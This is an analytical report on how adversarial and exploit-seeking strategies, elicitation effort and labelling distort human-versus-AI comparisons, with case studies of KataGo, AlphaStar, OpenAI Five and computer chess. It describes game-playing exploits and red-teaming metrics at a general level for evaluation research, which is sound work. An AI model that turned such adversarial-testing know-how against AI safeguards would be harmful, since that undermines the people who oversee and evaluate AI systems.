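# How adversarial testing strategies distort comparisons between human and AI ability

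## How a tester's strategy enters a human-AI comparison

Researchers compare human and AI ability by giving people and an AI system the same task, such as a board game, an exam or a programming job, and comparing the system's result with the human result, called the human baseline. The meaning of the comparison depends on how the people approach the task. They may make a normal best effort, trying to do the task well without tailoring their approach to a machine opponent. Exploit-seeking play instead means choosing actions because they may trigger a weakness of this particular system, even if they would be poor against a competent human. Adversarial testing is deliberate exploit-seeking, and it is a good way to find faults. It becomes a problem when someone treats its results as a measure of who is better at the task.

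KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, plays better than the top human professionals, but Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, beat it in 2022. Pelrine was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. Pelrine used a trick that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) concludes that a system can surpass the best professionals in typical situations and still do worse than an amateur in certain others.

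The games between Pelrine and KataGo do not by themselves settle who is better at Go, because "better" could refer to several quantities. Statisticians use the word estimand for the exact quantity a study is trying to estimate, as distinct from the number it obtains. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a medical example. Suppose a trial compared three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise but would not improve the comparison, because the two figures estimate different things. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, makes the same point about public rankings of AI agents, where an order that holds under one estimand may not hold under another. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*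 (2026) describes a benchmark score as an observation that a model, an instrument and a protocol produce together, rather than an intrinsic property of the model. When a human tester is part of the test, the tester's strategy is part of the protocol.

### Three quantities that share the name "ability"

Average-case performance is a system's average result against the opponents or tasks it ordinarily meets. This average may differ between populations of opponents, such as club players, professionals and rival programs.

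Exploitability replaces the average with a worst case. Write π for the system's policy, meaning its rule for choosing a move in every situation, and σ for the policy of an opponent. Let u(σ, π) be the opponent's expected payoff when the two meet. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of π is

e(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

where v is the value of the game, the payoff the opponent's side would expect if both sides played perfectly. In words, exploitability is how much the best possible opponent of this one fixed system gains beyond the value of the game under perfect play. Where the two seats differ, as White and Black do in chess, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, work out the loss for each seat and take the mean. The definition assumes a frozen system, one that does not learn from the games it faces during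 the test.

In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy with the best average performance against a population can also be the most exploitable. If a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the game's value v is 0. Against a population that throws scissors 80% of the time, and rock and paper 10% each, a player who always throws rock averages 0.8 − 0.1 = +0.7, the highest average possible. That player's exploitability is 1, also the highest possible, because an opponent who notices can throw paper every time. A player who chooses among the three throws at random with equal probability averages 0 against any population and has an exploitability of 0.

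Timbers and colleagues point out another reason that exploitability is a crude measure of skill. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that resigns on every first move, because the right opponent beats either of them every time. Hardly anyone would call the two programs equally good at chess. The researchers suggest also considering how hard the exploit is to find, for example by measuring how much training an attacking program needs before it starts to win.

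The third quantity is the most a system can do under strong elicitation. Elicitation is testers' effort to get an AI system to show what it can do. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute lists the usual methods: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to tools such as a command line, generating several answers and keeping the best, and scaffolds, which are programs around a model that guide it through repeated steps. The institute aims for the upper limit because it wants to know what a skilled or malicious user might get out of a model. It reports that such methods can help as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold.

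Controlled experiments also support this, though the size of the effect is uncertain. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds. This excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. One scaffold also had different tools, which may explain some of the difference. Even 14 points is more than the gap between many neighbouring systems on a leaderboard. Scores also depend on how successes are counted. On tau2-bench, a benchmark for AI agents, Huang found that crediting a system with success in any of four attempts, instead of in a single attempt, raised scores by 17.7 to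 20.4 points.

Exploitability and elicited capability are both maxima. Exploitability is a maximum over an opponent's choices and counts against the system, while elicited capability is a maximum over ways of running the system and counts in its favour. Nobody can compute either one exactly for a large problem. Go has around 10^170 positions, far too many to search for a perfect counter-strategy, so a successful attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Starace reports that the evaluation organisation METR likewise treats its published capability figures as reasonable lower bounds, since better elicitation might raise them. Both figures depend partly on how hard the testers tried, so a week of failed attacks may mean that the system is robust or that the testers needed more time.

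### Why one rating cannot hold all of this

Game players usually sum up strength in an Elo rating, a number on a scale where the difference between two players predicts their expected score. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by D points, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The 400 is a convention that sets the size of a point. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) writes the same curve with an adjustable scaling factor. The rating difference implied by a score E is D = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E)). Equal players have D = 0, and a player who scores 90% is about 382 points ahead.

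The formula rests on the strong assumption that rating differences add up. If A is rated 100 points above B and B is rated 100 above C, then A must be 200 above C and the favourite against C. This fails in non-transitive games, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. No three ratings can fit these results, because rock would have to be rated above scissors, scissors above paper, and paper above rock.

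A rating system will still produce ratings from such results, but they depend on who plays whom and how often. Suppose three players play a noisy version of rock-paper-scissors, in which each wins 90% of games against the one they beat. Rock often plays Scissors, and Scissors often plays Paper, but Rock and Paper never meet. Rock's rating settles 382 points above Scissors's, which settles 382 points above Paper's. The total gap of 763 points predicts that Rock would score nearly 99% against Paper, when in fact Rock would score 10%. Leaving out a different pairing would put a different player on top.

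This is a small instance of a theorem from Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*. Whenever the true results do not fit the additive pattern that Elo assumes, at least two schedules give the same players different final ratings. Playing more games does not remove this dependence on the schedule. Some evaluators therefore avoid Elo. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used rating methods that allow for cycles to compare game-playing programs.

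Most real games mix a transitive part with a cyclic one, according to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), and Elo works well enough if the transitive part dominates. An exploit, however, adds a cycle. Wang and colleagues trained a program that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals. They treat this cycle as the mark of an exploit, because a program that beat KataGo and everyone else would simply be a stronger Go player.

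### The same two players at four different ratings

A tester's choice of strategy can move a rating even when only one human and one AI system are involved. Suppose that a human scores 10% against an AI in normal play and 90% with an exploit, and that the AI is frozen. If the human uses the exploit in a share q of the games, the expected score is

(1 − q)(0.10) + q(0.90)

The Elo formula then converts the score into an apparent difference in strength.

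| Share of games using the exploit (q) | Human's expected score | Implied Elo difference for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −382 |
| 0.25 | 30% | −147 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 90% | +382 |

The human comes out anywhere from far weaker than the AI to far stronger, though only q varies between rows, and q describes how someone decided to run the match. The human knows the same amount about the game in every row, and the program chooses its moves by the same rule.

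Even a small q noticeably changes the comparison. If one game in twenty is an exploit game, the human's expected score rises from 10% to 14% and the implied difference moves from −382 to about −315. In a twenty-game match with five exploit games, the human expects 6 points, with 1.5 from the fifteen normal games and 4.5 from the exploit games. A stronger human who scores 30% by ordinary good play also expects 6 points. Someone who sees only the final score cannot tell these players apart, though one understands the game much better and the other relies on a trick that might stop working after the next software update.

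The example is another form of Hamilton and colleagues' theorem. If we treat "the human playing normally" and "the human using the exploit" as separate entrants, q is the schedule. An evaluator who reports one rating for the human has averaged the two entrants, using weights that nobody chose for a scientific reason.

### Which way the error runs

In the example, the AI leads by 382 points when both sides simply play well. A test meant to measure that lead will understate it if the tester uses a working exploit. With q = 0.25, the AI appears only 147 points ahead.

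A failed attempt at anti-AI play has the opposite effect. A human who picks strange moves to confuse a program plays weaker moves than usual, and gains nothing if the program copes. If the human's score drops from 10% to 5% as a result, the implied rating gap grows by about 130 points, to about 512, because of the human's plan rather than the program's strength. This error is easier to miss because a heavy loss to a strong program seems to confirm what people already believed, whereas an amateur's win over a champion program makes everyone ask how it happened.

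Programs can profit from exploits as well. Li and colleagues warn that search methods developed against a fixed opponent may overfit to that opponent's flaws, so they make the current champion the next opponent whenever progress levels off. Similarly, a program tuned against a small panel of human testers could gain a larger lead over that panel than it would have over other people.

Expert elicitation introduces its own error because it raises measured capability above what ordinary users obtain, and even plain direct testing can do this. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten written medical scenarios to three language models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Members of the public who consulted the same models about the same scenarios named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The gap arose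 because users often left out symptoms and did not always take up a correct suggestion. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are old by now, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current ones. The 94.9% score fairly describes how these models perform when given the full case, but it is a poor guide to what a worried person at home will learn from them.

Weak elicitation, by contrast, makes AI look worse than it is. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of published evaluations and found that the median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best then available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. That gap is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers that stated when testing took place, the gap was only 3.52 points, so the larger figure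 depends on estimated dates. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. The study does not show that better models would have reversed any particular finding, but a failure reported in such a paper is evidence about one configuration, which may be well short of what AI systems could do at the time.

Whether one of these numbers is misleading depends on the question someone uses it to answer. Imagine a Go website that offers a cash prize to anyone who beats its program. The owner should plan for the 90% as soon as the exploit becomes public, because relying on the 10% from normal play would be ruinous. For a student choosing a teacher, the 10% is the useful number, since the exploit is of little help in learning to play well against people.

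Tests of language models divide in the same way. Red teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or behave in undesirable ways, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes it as "adversarial rather than population-representative". Its usual result, the attack success rate, measures what determined attackers achieve under a stated counting rule. A randomized trial of human uplift measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance across a population of users. Regulators may want both kinds of result. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it, requires companies to match their elicitation both to the capabilities of potential misusers and to the model's expected use. A skilled attacker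 with days to spare will get different results from a model than a customer with one hurried question, so a company may well need two sets of tests to meet this requirement.

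## How people change their play when they know the opponent is a machine

A tester's strategy can distort a human-AI comparison only if people play differently against machines. Experimental economists have gathered evidence on this for more than fifty years, largely as a by-product of using computer players in laboratory games to hold one side's behaviour steady while they watched the humans on the other. March (2019) reviewed 90 of these studies in a working paper, *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. A journal version, *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence*, followed in 2021.

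March finds that people often change their behaviour when computers replace human opponents. They generally become more selfish and more rational, where "rational" means closer to what game theory predicts for players who care only about their own winnings. They also often learn to exploit the computer, even when its program adapts to them and they know little about it beforehand.

People contribute about half as much in public goods games when the other players are computers. In these games, each player receives some money and can keep it or pay it into a common fund that benefits everyone. The group does best if everybody pays in, but each individual does best by paying nothing. Merely suspecting that a computer is involved can also change how people play. In an asset-market experiment by Farjam and Kirchkamp, which March includes, some traders knew that everyone in the market was human,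 while others thought that computers might be trading too. Price bubbles were smaller in the second group, although no computer took part in either.

People do not always beat machines. In a simulated market, they earned more than many simple learning programs but could not beat one that only imitated other players. Sophisticated trading programs have also earned more than people in experimental auctions.

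Much of this literature is only indirect evidence about matches against modern AI. Most experimenters told participants in detail how the computer would play. Knowing the opponent's rule makes the problem easier, so some of the extra rationality may come from this information. The shift also depends on the game. March reports little difference in several auction experiments and in a study of games where one player's gain is the other's loss, a category that includes chess, Go and StarCraft.

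A newer meta-analysis, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), pooled 146 studies in which the human and artificial partners performed equally well. People were much less generous and helpful towards artificial partners, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their strategic choices in economic games differed by only 0.09 standard deviations and their task performance by 0.01, and neither difference was statistically significant. These results seem hard to reconcile with March's finding that people play more rationally against machines. One possible explanation is that March's review includes many programs with fixed strategies that participants knew about, whereas Zhou and colleagues included only artificial partners that matched a human's performance. People may change their strategy mainly when they can adapt to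 something specific in how the machine plays.

### Less kindness towards machines

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to be selfish, or because they expect it to cooperate and feel free to take advantage of it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger et al., 2021) tested these explanations in nine experiments with 1,975 participants in total. Participants played a single game for money, either with an anonymous human or with an AI agent whose choices imitated those of earlier human players.

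In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. When the first player let them decide, 75% of second players shared with a human but only 34% shared with an AI. They had expected similar behaviour from both, with 79% predicting that a human first player would cooperate and 83% predicting this of an AI.

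The other games varied what a player could gain by refusing to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, both players choose at the same time, and each earns more by defecting against someone who cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 50 points instead of 100 and leaves the other player with nothing. In the Reciprocity game, one player makes the final choice after the other has taken a risk purely out of kindness.

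| Decision | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | 43% | 22% |

The clear differences between how people play against machines and against other people appear in games where a player can gain by defecting. In the Stag Hunt, players could have finished ahead of the AI by giving up some points, but few did, which suggests that a wish to beat the machine is not the main cause. Players who took advantage of a cooperative AI in the Reciprocity game also felt much less guilty than those who did the same to a person.

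The Trust result is strong, and it held up in follow-up experiments that described the AI differently. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken results are weaker. Their p-values of 0.028 and 0.025 come from one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction, and both would be slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold in two-tailed tests. The Chicken effect was also smaller in the follow-ups.

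"Exploitation" here means taking advantage of someone's kindness, not finding a weakness in a program. A chess player isn't expected to give the opponent points, so has no kindness to withdraw. Still, the experiments show that people can treat a machine differently without thinking it is hostile or incompetent.

### Expecting a better reasoner

Beliefs about the machine's skill matter more directly in a guessing game known as the beauty contest. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) uses a version in which three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. If everyone chose at random, the average would be about 50 and the target about 33. Players who expect this choose 33, players who expect others to choose 33 choose 22, and so on down to zero, which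 game theory predicts if everyone reasons this way to the end. A low number therefore suggests that a player expects the others to reason several steps ahead.

In one experiment, 72 students played against two other students and later against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The average choice fell from 29 against people to 23 against the models (p = 0.004), and the share of students choosing zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3% (p = 0.024). Of the eleven students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone would share the prize.

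The order of play weakens this result. Every student faced people first, so some may have chosen lower numbers later because they had thought about the game longer. In one of the four sessions, the game against people was the first task. Without that session, the average difference drops to 4.1 points and is no longer significant (p = 0.153). The share of zeros still rises from 5.6% to 16.7%, but this increase is only borderline significant (p = 0.066). The study also suggests that the best strategic reasoners changed their play most, though it gives the size of that group as 12 in one place and 17 in another.

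The students were wrong about these two models, which both chose 50. Any number below 50 would have beaten them, so the average student gained nothing by moving from 29 to 23. People can change their play because of what they believe about AI in general, and the change may not help against the system they are playing.

### Separating the opponent from its label

When an evaluator replaces a human opponent with an openly identified AI, the opponent's behaviour changes and so does its label. To see why this matters, let R(b, l) be a person's average result against behaviour b under label l. The difference between an open match with an AI and an open match with a human is

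R(AI, "AI") − R(human, "human") = [R(AI, "AI") − R(AI, "human")] + [R(AI, "human") − R(human, "human")]

The first bracket is the effect of the label with the opponent's behaviour held fixed, and the second is the effect of the behaviour with the label held fixed. An experiment that runs only the two open matches measures the sum of these effects and cannot show how large each one is.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a human or a learning program. They told about half of each group the truth about their partner and lied to the rest. The program was better than people at keeping its partner cooperative, but the label "bot" lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled that advantage. Someone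 who saw only the results from participants who were told the truth would have concluded that the program was no better than a person at encouraging cooperation. The researchers also told 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

Other researchers have separated the effect of the label "machine" from the effect of how the machine plays by building a program that plays like a person, which avoids lying to participants. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had 1,847 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against humans, a program that copied human play, or a program that maximised its own profit. People cooperated most with humans, less with the imitator and least with the profit-maximiser. Since the imitator played much like a person, the drop from human to imitator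 is mostly a reaction to the label. The drop from imitator to profit-maximiser is harder to interpret because participants knew which program they faced, so both the description and the behaviour changed.

The effect of labelling a player as AI seems to depend on whether people can act on the label. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports on a three-player bargaining game with 2,234 participants, in which some players were labelled as AI although all were human. In groups that contained both labels, the players labelled as AI earned about 18% less, mostly because they got worse terms in the deals they joined and less because they were left out of deals. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found no detectable label effect among 236 people who played a public goods game alongside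 one program. Those players saw only the group's total contribution, so they could not single the program out. A one-on-one match is closer to the bargaining game, because a player can respond to every move the opponent makes.

Most of these experiments concern cooperation, but *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) studies a contest. Two players bid for a prize of 100 points over 30 rounds. Both pay their final bid, but only the higher bidder wins. If the bids stand at 100 and 95, the player who is behind can stop and lose 95, or bid 105 and, if that wins, lose only 5. The other player then faces the same choice, so the bids can climb well past the value of the prize.

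The researchers told 1,395 participants true things about their opponent, such as that it was a human, "an AI", "an AI trained to play optimally", or equally likely to be either of two types. For the same actual opponent, mentioning that it might be human raised the median price by 6.7 points, while mentioning that it might be an optimal AI lowered it by 8.8 points. Calling it just "an AI" had no detectable effect. A match organiser who announces "you will face a superhuman AI" may therefore get different play from one who announces "you will face an AI". The study measured how far people pushed the bidding, not how skilfully they played, so we can't tell from it which announcement would produce the better human baseline.

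### AlphaStar, announced and anonymous

The AI company DeepMind built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. According to Smithsonian Magazine, an early version beat the professional player Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, five times in a row, and also beat his teammate Dario Wünsch. In January 2019, Komincz beat a newer version in a live match in front of tens of thousands of viewers.

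Komincz won partly by exploiting how AlphaStar responded to raids. He landed a small force in AlphaStar's base, withdrew it when the defenders arrived, and then sent it back. AlphaStar kept turning its main army around to deal with the raid, which gave Komincz time to build a stronger army. A competent human would probably have left a few units behind to defend the base.

Combining this game with the earlier ones into a five-to-one score for AlphaStar would be a mistake. Komincz knew that the opponent was a program and had already lost to its predecessor five times. The program had also changed, including how it viewed the map. One game is not enough to determine how much of the reversal came from Komincz's experience, the exploit or the new version.

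Later that year DeepMind tested AlphaStar differently, entering it anonymously on the European ladder, the public ranking system that matches StarCraft II players with opponents of similar strength. Blizzard, the game's publisher, explained in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that DeepMind wanted to measure performance when players use "their usual mix of strategies". In this report's terms, that is average-case performance against people making a normal best effort. AlphaStar did not learn from the ladder games, so each tested version stayed the same throughout.

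Every human opponent had opted in to playing AlphaStar, so they knew they might face it but not in which matches. Volunteers may differ from other players, for instance by being more curious about AI, and some may have watched Komincz's win and hoped to repeat it.

Even so, the uncertainty gave them a good reason to play normally. Imagine a trick that raises a player's chance of beating AlphaStar by 40 percentage points but lowers the chance of beating a human by 5. If p is the probability that the next opponent is AlphaStar, using the trick every time pays only when

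40p > 5(1 − p)

or when p is above one in nine. AlphaStar played only a small number of games, so the true probability was probably far lower, and these games counted towards players' normal ratings. In an announced match p is 1, and the trick always pays.

The disguise was imperfect. According to Scientific American, after 50 games some players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Replays showed actions that would be extremely difficult for a human. DeepMind then took further steps to hide the accounts.

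DeepMind (2019) reported that the final version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races. A player's reading of the scientific paper, in the forum thread *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races*, gives the final results as 25 wins in 30 games with the Protoss race and 18 in 30 with each of the other two. That is 61 wins in 90 games, or 68%, which looks modest for such a high ranking because the ladder kept matching AlphaStar with strong opponents. The samples are also small, so the true win rate behind 18 wins in 30 games could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 77%.

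These are good results for the question DeepMind asked, but they are weak evidence about exploitability, since the trial gave players little reason to look for exploits and little chance to practise one. Komincz's win is better evidence on that point, even though it is a single game.

### OpenAI Five and the 99% win rate

OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach with OpenAI Five, its system for the team video game Dota 2. After the system beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against it for a few days under the name OpenAI Five Arena. Players knew they were facing a machine, and OpenAI invited them to find out whether anyone could exploit it.

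OpenAI Five finished with 7,215 wins and 42 losses, a win rate of 99.4%. The wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned. Removing these leaves 4,075 wins in 4,117 completed games:

4,075 / 4,117 ≈ 99.0%

Leaving out the abandoned games, instead of counting them as wins, raises the loss rate from 0.58% to 1.02% and lowers the implied Elo lead over this pool of opponents from about 894 points to 795. Neither treatment is obviously right. Many teams probably quit because they were losing, and those games should count as wins, but other teams may have been disconnected or lost interest.

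One team won ten of the 42 games that OpenAI Five lost, and it did so by repeating a strategy. The other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32 wins, hardly more than one each, which could reflect luck or unusually good ordinary play. Luck is a poor explanation for the ten wins, because a team with a 1% chance in each game would need about a thousand games, on average, to win that many. The team may have been much stronger than most teams that played, but its reliance on one strategy suggests that it had found a real weakness.

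A pooled win rate barely shows such a weakness. If that team had lost all ten of those games, OpenAI Five's win rate in completed games would have been 99.2% instead of 99.0%. The difference is small because only one team was using the strategy successfully.

Estimating how well the strategy worked would also require knowing how many times the team tried it and failed. Suppose, for illustration, that the team won ten games in twelve attempts. OpenAI Five would then have won only 17% of games against this strategy, while winning 99% overall. If one opponent in ten copied the strategy with equal success, the overall rate would fall to about 91%.

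This does not show that the Arena's human players were collectively better at Dota 2 than OpenAI Five's 99% win rate suggests. The win rate also doesn't prove that OpenAI Five was hard to exploit, since most visitors had little time to search for a weakness and a team that found one had no obligation to share it. A study of exploitability should report results by team and by strategy, and let successful teams play again to see whether their methods keep working.

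AlphaStar's 68% win rate and OpenAI Five's 99% are not comparable, because the ladder selected AlphaStar's opponents for their strength, while OpenAI Five played anyone who turned up. Both results are for systems from 2019, and they are useful here mainly because the two companies made very different choices about what to tell the players.

### What hiding the opponent can fix

Blinding here means keeping people from knowing whether they face a human or an AI. It removes much of the incentive to prepare an exploit, as the ladder example shows, and it can reduce the effect of being told that the opponent is an AI. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), people trusted a known AI less than a known human (62% against 73%) and cooperated with it less often in the Prisoner's Dilemma (49% against 57%). When participants did not know which they faced, the expected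 payoffs were no different from those between humans.

For a blind comparison within a recent experiment, Ferraz and Houf told 160 pairs only that each participant would face "an opponent". Both players were human in 49 of these pairs, and one was an AI in the other 111. Across all pairs in the experiment, both blind and informed, facing an AI lowered the median price by 9.3 points after adjusting for what people had been told. The researchers assigned conditions by session rather than by individual, so other differences between sessions may have affected this estimate.

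The same experiment shows that blinding has limits, because participants may form their own suspicions whatever the organisers say. After the last round, 90% of those who had faced an AI guessed that their opponent was an AI, but so did 67% of those who had faced a human. Even among participants whom the researchers had truthfully told they were facing a human, 61% guessed AI. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a player who has heard nothing about AI believes the opponent is a person. Asking players to guess after each match can help check this, though their guesses may depend on how the match went.

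People can also adapt to a machine without any label. Ferraz and Houf's AI agents never gave up when they were only one bid behind, so a participant could win a round only by raising the bid again while already ahead. Against humans, the typical participant did this about once per round. Against the agents, participants did it roughly ten more times per round than against humans described the same way. The agents responded more slowly, which left more time for extra bids and may explain part of the increase. Some participants may also have noticed that raising their own bid won rounds.

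Over thirty rounds against the same unchanging opponent, a person can learn its habits. Researchers who want to measure ordinary play should therefore limit how often each person meets the same system and hide that it is an AI. If they are looking for exploits, they should tell players that the opponent is an AI, allow many rematches, and record how many attempts each success took.

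## Anti-computer play in chess and what it costs the player

By the 1990s, many chess masters had adapted to the habits of chess programs. Against computers, they kept positions closed, made slow plans and chose openings they would rarely try against a person. This anti-computer play won some important games, but it also took players away from the chess they knew best, so it could make humans look weaker than they were.

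### Why slow plans troubled search programs

The chess programs of that period chose their moves by searching through each legal move, then each possible reply, and so on up to some limit. They scored the positions at the end of each line, mainly by counting the pieces on both sides, and picked the move that led to the best score they could force.

The limit mattered because the work grows so quickly. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so searching one half-move deeper (a single move by one side) multiplies the number of positions by about 30. A technique called alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot affect the final choice. At best, it reduces this factor to the square root of 30, or about 5.5. In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. With perfect pruning, that is enough for

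log(36 billion) / log(5.5) ≈ 14 half-moves

or seven moves by each side. Real searches are uneven and go deeper where one move forces the next. Even so, doubling the machine's speed adds less than one half-move.

A plan that takes fifteen moves to work lies beyond this limit, and the program can respond to it only if its scoring rules happen to cover the danger. Müller and Schaeffer (2018), in *Man Versus Machine*, list the situations where this hurt programs most. One was the closed position, where pawns block each other and the pieces manoeuvre behind them for many moves before any captures. Another was the permanently trapped piece, because a program might count a bishop at full value even if enemy pawns had shut it in for the rest of the game. In quiet positions, programs often made aggressive moves that weakened their own side.

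Counting pieces also made programs too quick to capture them. In 1985 Garry Kasparov, soon to be world champion, played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. Kasparov (2010) recalled getting out of trouble in one game by offering a sacrifice that the computer should have refused.

Programs also relied on opening books, which are stored lists of good moves for the start of the game. An unusual early move took the program out of its book and forced it to work out its own plan.

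In 1984 David Levy, an International Master (the title below grandmaster), used the slow approach to beat Cray Blitz, the reigning computer champion, 4–0. His policy was to "do nothing but do it very well". Five years later Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, beat Levy by the same score.

Specialists like Levy make the historical results harder to interpret. At the Aegon tournaments, held in The Hague from 1986 to 1997, every game paired a human with a program. Müller and Schaeffer note that the early human teams included players who prided themselves on beating computers with anti-computer strategies. The humans won 53–43 in 1988, and the programs won 155–132 in 1995. By then grandmasters had joined the human side, so these scores do not measure how fast the programs improved against a fixed group of players.

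### Kasparov against Deep Blue

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in a six-game match in February 1996 and lost the opening game. The machine gave up a pawn in a way that Kasparov thought no computer would. He wrote in *Time* soon afterwards that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to see that it would win the pawn back six moves later.

For the rest of the match, Kasparov avoided giving Deep Blue "any concrete goal to calculate toward". In one game he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening, and Deep Blue could not relate the new position to similar ones in its database. He won three of the last five games and drew the other two, winning the match 4–2. The full match score implies that Kasparov was about 120 Elo points stronger, while the last five games alone imply about 240. His new approach may explain the difference, but five games are too few to rule out luck.

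IBM then doubled the machine's speed and hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work full-time on its chess knowledge. The rematch took place in May 1997. Schaeffer and Plaat describe it game by game in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, which lets readers separate Kasparov's choices from later claims about how those choices hurt him.

Kasparov opened the first game quietly, gave up a rook for a lesser piece and a pawn to reach a type of position that computers handled badly, and won. In the second, he chose a passive line of the Ruy Lopez, an opening that often leads to closed positions. Deep Blue played the closed position very well, and Kasparov resigned. He began the third game with the rarely played Mieses Opening, which moves a pawn one square, and the fourth with an opening he had never used in a tournament. The third, fourth and fifth games were draws. In the sixth, he chose the Caro-Kann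 Defence, which he seldom played against people. He made a mistake on his seventh move and resigned after nineteen. Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

Schaeffer and Plaat argue that Kasparov was "asking for trouble" by choosing openings in which he had little experience. Kasparov later wrote that by playing anti-computer chess he had also played "anti-Kasparov chess". The sixth game is the best evidence for Schaeffer and Plaat's argument. They think Kasparov probably played two standard moves in the wrong order, and a player who used the opening regularly would be less likely to do that. Others suggested at the time that he had entered the line deliberately.

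This explanation fits the middle games less well. Kasparov had a dominating position in the third game and missed at least one win in the fourth, so the strange openings had not ruined his chances. He also said that losing the second game had left him unable to concentrate as usual. He had complained that he could not see Deep Blue's recent games, so he had prepared for a program that IBM had since changed.

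Kasparov's best-known mistake of the match was resigning the second game when he could have forced a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of attacks on the enemy king. This mistake had little to do with openings. The drawing line was slightly too long for Deep Blue's search, and Kasparov missed it too. He may have assumed that a machine would not have allowed a draw, but that is a guess. If he had found the draw and the later games had gone the same way, the match would have ended 3–3. That half-point would have reduced Deep Blue's implied lead from 58 Elo points to zero.

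Kasparov's six-game match against Deep Blue was too short to show whether anti-computer openings moderately weakened his play. Suppose the two were equally strong, and unfamiliar openings lowered Kasparov's strength by 100 rating points and Deep Blue's by 50. Kasparov's expected score would fall from 3 to about 2.6, a smaller loss than the half-point he gave away by resigning the second game.

### Kramnik against Deep Fritz

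Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor as classical world champion, had much better conditions for anti-computer play in October 2002. Before his eight-game match against the program Deep Fritz in Bahrain, its developers froze the code and gave him a copy to practise against for several months.

Kramnik led 3–1 after four games, having won the second and third by playing conservatively for long-term advantages. In the fifth he lost a piece through a simple oversight. In the sixth, he recalls in a foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, he decided to sacrifice material because he was a point ahead. The program defended accurately, and Kramnik resigned. The last two games were draws, so the match ended 4–4.

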